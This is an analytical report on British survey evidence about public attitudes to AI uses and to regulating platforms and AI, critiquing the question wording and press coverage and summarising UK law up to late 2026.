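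### Chatbots

The 2024 survey added mental health chatbots and large language models, the kind of AI behind general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of those surveyed, 61% had heard of large language models and 40% had used one for at least one of the tasks in the survey, most often to look for answers or recommendations. 63% thought they were beneficial and 47% were concerned, and the net benefit score was 0.38. The most common worry, at 66%, was that people would lose their ability to solve problems or think critically. These figures are two years old, and the share of users is probably much higher now.

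Opinions of mental health chatbots were much worse. 36% thought they were beneficial and 63% were concerned, for a score of −0.56. A third thought a chatbot could help prevent isolation because it feels like talking to a person, but 68% feared it would isolate people by replacing human contact. Just 7% had used one. The report says this represents about two million people, but 7% of the 68.3 million population it cites is nearly five million, and 7% of adults alone would be nearly four million.

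Among people with few digital skills, 41% saw large language models as beneficial and 38% were concerned about them, both lower than among the public as a whole. This looks more like unfamiliarity than opposition, and a net benefit score would not distinguish the two.

### Differences between groups

The larger samples of Black and Asian respondents allowed some comparisons that weren't possible with the 2022 survey. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. With 198 Black respondents, the margin of error on the 57% is about 7 points before weighting, so the gap is clear. But 80% of each group thought large language models were beneficial, well above the figure for the public as a whole, so these respondents were not simply more suspicious of AI.

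People on low incomes gave most uses lower scores than people on higher incomes, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, digital skills and other differences. They may expect these systems to be used on them, for example when they claim benefits or apply for a loan. The fourth wave of the government tracker, reported in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found something similar among people who rarely use digital technology. They recognised that AI could be good for society but were less likely to expect any benefit for themselves.

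*Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, uses the 2024 data to compare the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third.

| Net benefit score | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
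| Police facial recognition | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loan repayment risk | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Welfare eligibility | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People's politics made a large difference to their opinions of AI in policing and welfare, but little difference to their opinions of AI in cancer detection or of large language models. The answers on policing and welfare probably reflect people's existing views of the police and the benefits system as well as their views of AI. The comparison leaves out the middle third of each scale, which makes the country look more divided than it is. Most of the political differences remained after Sippy and colleagues allowed for income, age and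 other characteristics, but the relationships were fairly weak.

The left-wing and right-wing groups differed mainly in how concerned they were. Mental health chatbots were seen as beneficial by 36% of the left-wing group and 35% of the right-wing group, but 68% of the left-wing group were concerned about them, compared with 59% of the right-wing group. The left-wing group was also more worried that police facial recognition would lead to false accusations (63% compared with 45%).

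The libertarian results are harder to explain. Sippy and colleagues suggest that libertarians may prefer driverless cars because they value having more choice. But the scale's standard questions cover topics such as tougher sentences and teaching children to obey authority, so a "libertarian" here is someone with liberal social views, who may or may not favour free markets. People who want tougher sentences also like police facial recognition, which is less surprising.

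People on the left were more worried about job losses than people on the right for every AI use where the survey offered that concern as an option. The gap was largest for care robots, at 62% compared with 44%. More recently, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* (May 2026) presented the first wave of a new tracker on AI and work. The tracker found widespread fear about AI's effects on jobs and society in every group, though people were somewhat less worried about their own jobs.

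## Support for regulating platforms and AI

The 2022 survey asked the same 4,000 or so people about controlling AI and about controlling platforms within a few minutes. The questions were worded quite differently, so it helps to see them side by side.

| Question (shortened) | Answers allowed | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| What, if anything, should platforms do about content that poses a risk of harm? | Any number | Ban or suspend users who create it (79%); remove it (73%); make it easier to report (69%); stop paid promotion of it (68%) |
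| What, if anything, should the government do about it? | Any number | Large fines for platforms that fail to deal with it (72%); legal proceedings against them (66%) |
| What, if anything, would make you more comfortable with the use of AI? | Any number | Laws and regulations (62%); procedures for appealing to a human (59%); security of personal information (56%); clear explanations of how AI works (54%) |
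| Who should be most responsible for making sure AI is used safely? | Up to two | An independent regulator (41%); the companies developing it (26%) |
| Which statement about explaining AI decisions is closest to your opinion? | One | Humans should always decide and explain (31%); explain in some circumstances (26%) |

### Platforms

In a survey of 4,012 people, fewer than 1% said platforms should do nothing about harmful content. Fewer than 1% said platforms that fail to deal with it should face no consequences.

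Support for action was higher among older people. Among people aged 65 to 74, 88% wanted platforms to ban or suspend users who create harmful content and 79% wanted platforms to remove the content, compared with 69% and 61% of 18- to 24-year-olds. Young adults, who see the most harmful content, were the least likely to want it removed. They may be used to it, or they may worry more about losing their own accounts. Women were more likely than men to support bans (82% compared with 76%) and removal (77% compared with 69%).

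Support varied little with how people had voted in 2019. Enock and colleagues found that 83% of Conservative voters and 81% of Labour voters wanted bans or suspensions, while 78% and 74% wanted removal. The same two measures were the most popular among Liberal Democrats. The researchers left out the smaller parties because too few respondents had voted for them (only 34 for the Brexit Party, for example). Overall support for bans was 79%, so support among people who had not voted Conservative or Labour must have averaged about 76%.

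The paragraph in the report that should describe how support for government action varied instead repeats the one about platforms, so its percentages do not measure support for fines. The breakdown for government action is in a supplementary chart, whose caption lists sex, age, ethnicity and education but not voting. The evidence that support crosses party lines therefore comes from the question about platforms.

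The researchers also say that people favoured action by platforms even more than action by the government. This is uncertain because the two lists contained different measures. Suspending someone who posts abuse is a smaller step than taking a company to court, and people might have backed an equally small step by the government just as often.

### AI

The question about comfort offered seven measures, each chosen by between 38% and 62% of respondents. The most popular was laws and regulations that rule out some uses of technology and give guidance on AI in general.

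Younger people were much more likely than older people to say that the companies developing AI should be responsible for safety. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 43% chose the companies and 25% chose an independent regulator. Among people over 55, 17% chose the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute suggest that younger people expect more of developers because they have more experience of technology and its risks.

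This doesn't necessarily mean that young adults opposed regulation. "Responsible" could mean having a duty to make a product safe, or having the job of checking that it is. A drug company is responsible for the safety of its medicines, but a regulator still decides whether it can sell them. More people than the 41% who chose an independent regulator may also have wanted outside oversight, because respondents could choose only two answers and the other options included the government, international standards bodies and an oversight committee with citizen involvement.

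People can hold companies responsible without trusting them. Of the survey's respondents, 66% were somewhat or very concerned about a private company producing AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Fewer were concerned about another government body (51%), a not-for-profit organisation (46%) or university researchers (42%) producing it. For AI that predicts cancer risk, 61% were concerned about private companies and 44% about a government body.

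The last of the AI questions was about explanations. Respondents first read that AI can make decisions faster and more accurately than a human, but that it may not always be possible to explain them. They then chose one of four statements:

- Accuracy is more important than an explanation: 10%
- In some circumstances there should be an explanation, even if that makes the decision less accurate: 26%
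- There should always be an explanation, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate: 22%
- Humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them: 31%

The second statement was the most popular among people under 45, and the fourth among people aged 45 and over.

The researchers' conclusion that the public values explanations more than accuracy is a bit too simple. The 26% who wanted explanations in some circumstances would presumably accept unexplained decisions in others. Another 53% always wanted an explanation, but more than half of them chose the statement that also ruled out decisions by computers. Some of them may object to computers making decisions at all, even with a good explanation.

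Respondents also didn't know how much accuracy they would be giving up, or what the decision was about. Someone might insist on an explanation for a refused benefits claim but do without one for a cancer scan if that meant catching more tumours. The researchers acknowledge that they asked about governing AI as a whole, even though people's attitudes depend on how it is used.

### Comfort and support

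The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the AI report, *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’ to guide the use of AI* (2023), correctly says in its text that 62% chose laws and regulations when asked what would make them more comfortable. But its headline and the report's summary both present this as support.

Some people may feel more comfortable with AI if there are laws governing it but not support those laws, just as many people would feel safer with a police officer on every corner but wouldn't necessarily vote to pay for it. Others may already feel comfortable with AI, and so not choose laws as a source of comfort, but still think they are necessary. The share of people who supported regulation in 2022 could therefore have been higher or lower than 62%.

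It is also unclear what kind of regulation these people wanted, because the answer combined bans on some uses with guidance for all uses. Someone who wanted only a ban on autonomous weapons could have chosen it, as could someone who wanted a light code of practice and no bans.

Respondents also didn't have to make trade-offs. They could ask for laws without considering whether those laws might delay a useful product, and they could choose as many measures as they liked. At least 52% must have chosen both banning users and removing content, but the results don't show which they would choose if limited to one.

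The wording of the questions about platforms is a more serious problem. The preamble had just reminded respondents of hate speech, bullying and violence, so few people would object to removing "harmful content". Respondents also decided for themselves what was harmful, so two people who both chose removal might disagree about nearly every post.

Platforms also take down some posts they should have left up, and stricter rules usually lead them to take down more. None of the answer options mentioned this or any other harm to free speech. If respondents had read that one in ten removed posts would be harmless, fewer than 73% might have chosen removal.

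Still, these problems can't fully explain the results. People who opposed any action could choose "nothing", and less than 1% did. A one-sided introduction might raise support for removing content by 10 or 20 points, but it is unlikely to have reduced widespread opposition to that level. Respondents didn't simply tick everything either, since the share choosing each measure on the AI question ranged from 38% to 62%. At most 3% chose "nothing" on that question, but this is less informative because the answer could mean that they were already comfortable or that no measure would reassure them.

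Polls with different wording had similar results. The 2023 AI report cites a poll of 2,000 UK adults by the research company Public First, in which 62% supported a new government agency to regulate new AI models. Public First asked directly about support, and the match with the other 62% is a coincidence. On platforms, Enock and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which about seven in ten adults wanted social media companies to do more about harmful content. In the misinformation survey of March 2023, 72% were comfortable with platforms acting against misinformation behind the scenes.

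Enock and colleagues also cite a study that did consider the loss of free speech, *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, by Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023). It found that people in the US tended to prefer removing harmful misinformation to protecting free expression. This makes it less likely that British support for removal would fall sharply once people considered free speech. But the study was about misinformation in another country, and people may weigh removal against free speech differently for cruel jokes or extreme political opinions.

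Another kind of evidence comes from citizens' juries, in which a small group hears from experts and discusses an issue at length. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviews nine such deliberative studies alongside 14 surveys, and finds consistent demand for independent regulation. One group, which considered technologies such as facial recognition, wanted an independent body and penalties that matched the seriousness of the breach. These participants had time to think about the drawbacks, so their conclusions are harder to dismiss than survey answers given without much thought, but the groups were far too small to estimate what percentage of the country agrees.

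Most people in Britain probably wanted more regulation of both platforms and AI. The 2022 answers are much weaker evidence that they supported any particular law, or of how much they would give up to have it.

### Later polls

In their second survey, in late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute found that the share of people who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI had risen from 62% to 72%. The share who chose appeals had risen from 59% to 65%. The 10-point rise has a margin of error of about 2 points before weighting, so chance does not plausibly explain it. But as with the other comparisons between the two surveys, part of the rise could be due to the change of panel and to respondents generally ticking more boxes in the second survey.

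The press coverage again differed from the survey question, which asked about comfort with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI* (2025) kept to comfort this time, but Computer Weekly used the headline *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*.

Answers about responsibility changed even more. The share naming an independent regulator rose from 41% to 58%, and the share naming the companies developing AI rose from 26% to 58%. A difference in how many answers people could give may explain the increase for companies better than such a large change of opinion in two years. The second report's summary says 58% thought *both* should be responsible, but the results show 58% for each, so the share who chose both could be as low as 16%.

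The share of people who thought there should always be an explanation rose from 53% in 2022 to 62%. These figures include people who wanted humans to make the decisions, whose share rose from 31% to 37%. The report nevertheless says that views on explanations had changed little.

In the second survey, 88% of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. This question was more directly about regulation than the comfort question, so it is better evidence of support, although few people would want a seriously harmful product to stay on sale. Half of respondents felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt that they did.

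More recent polls have mostly come from organisations that want stronger regulation. In December 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute published a poll in which 89% supported an independent regulator for AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

The polling company Savanta surveyed 2,048 UK adults in January 2026 for the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that campaigns for stricter online safety laws. The charity's *Online safety consultation* (2026) reports that 73% supported new legislation to strengthen regulation and better protect children from online harm. The question included the benefit of the legislation in its wording, much as the 2022 questions did. Laws on the risks AI poses to children had 71% support, about seven times the share opposed.

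This poll includes voters from the populist right, who were almost absent from the 2022 party comparison. Support for a new online safety law was lowest among Reform UK voters, at 65%, compared with 85% among people who had voted Conservative in 2024, 81% among Liberal Democrats and 80% among Labour voters.

People may also be growing more cautious about AI itself. Researchers concluded this from a Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, conducted in June 2026 for King's Digital Futures Institute and RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI.

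### Where the law stands

Platforms now face some of the penalties that respondents favoured. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The harms report came out before the Act became law, but the bill predated the survey, so the timing is not evidence that the survey influenced the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the organisations behind the 2023 AI survey, included it in an evidence review for policymakers. This shows that the institute tried to influence policy, but not that the survey had any effect.

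The public's view of the Act is mixed. In the Savanta poll, 35% of parents felt that their children's online safety had started to improve since it came into force, while 60% thought Ofcom had not performed well on children's safety. The Molly Rose Foundation notes that the government has committed to bringing AI chatbots within the Act's scope. The government has also announced a social media ban for under-16s. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned the ban in his October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary" on AI.

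The UK still has no general AI law. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for a handful of AI companies (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). By December 2025, the technology minister had effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*).

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation with stronger independent oversight. The government's reply in November emphasised the role of existing regulators. At the end of that month, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that international principles should come before further national legislation. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on these principles in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner. Business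 Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for a dedicated AI law.

In October 2026, the government proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). Burnham has acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. For now, organisations that use AI in the UK must follow data protection, equality and consumer law, and the rules for their own industries.
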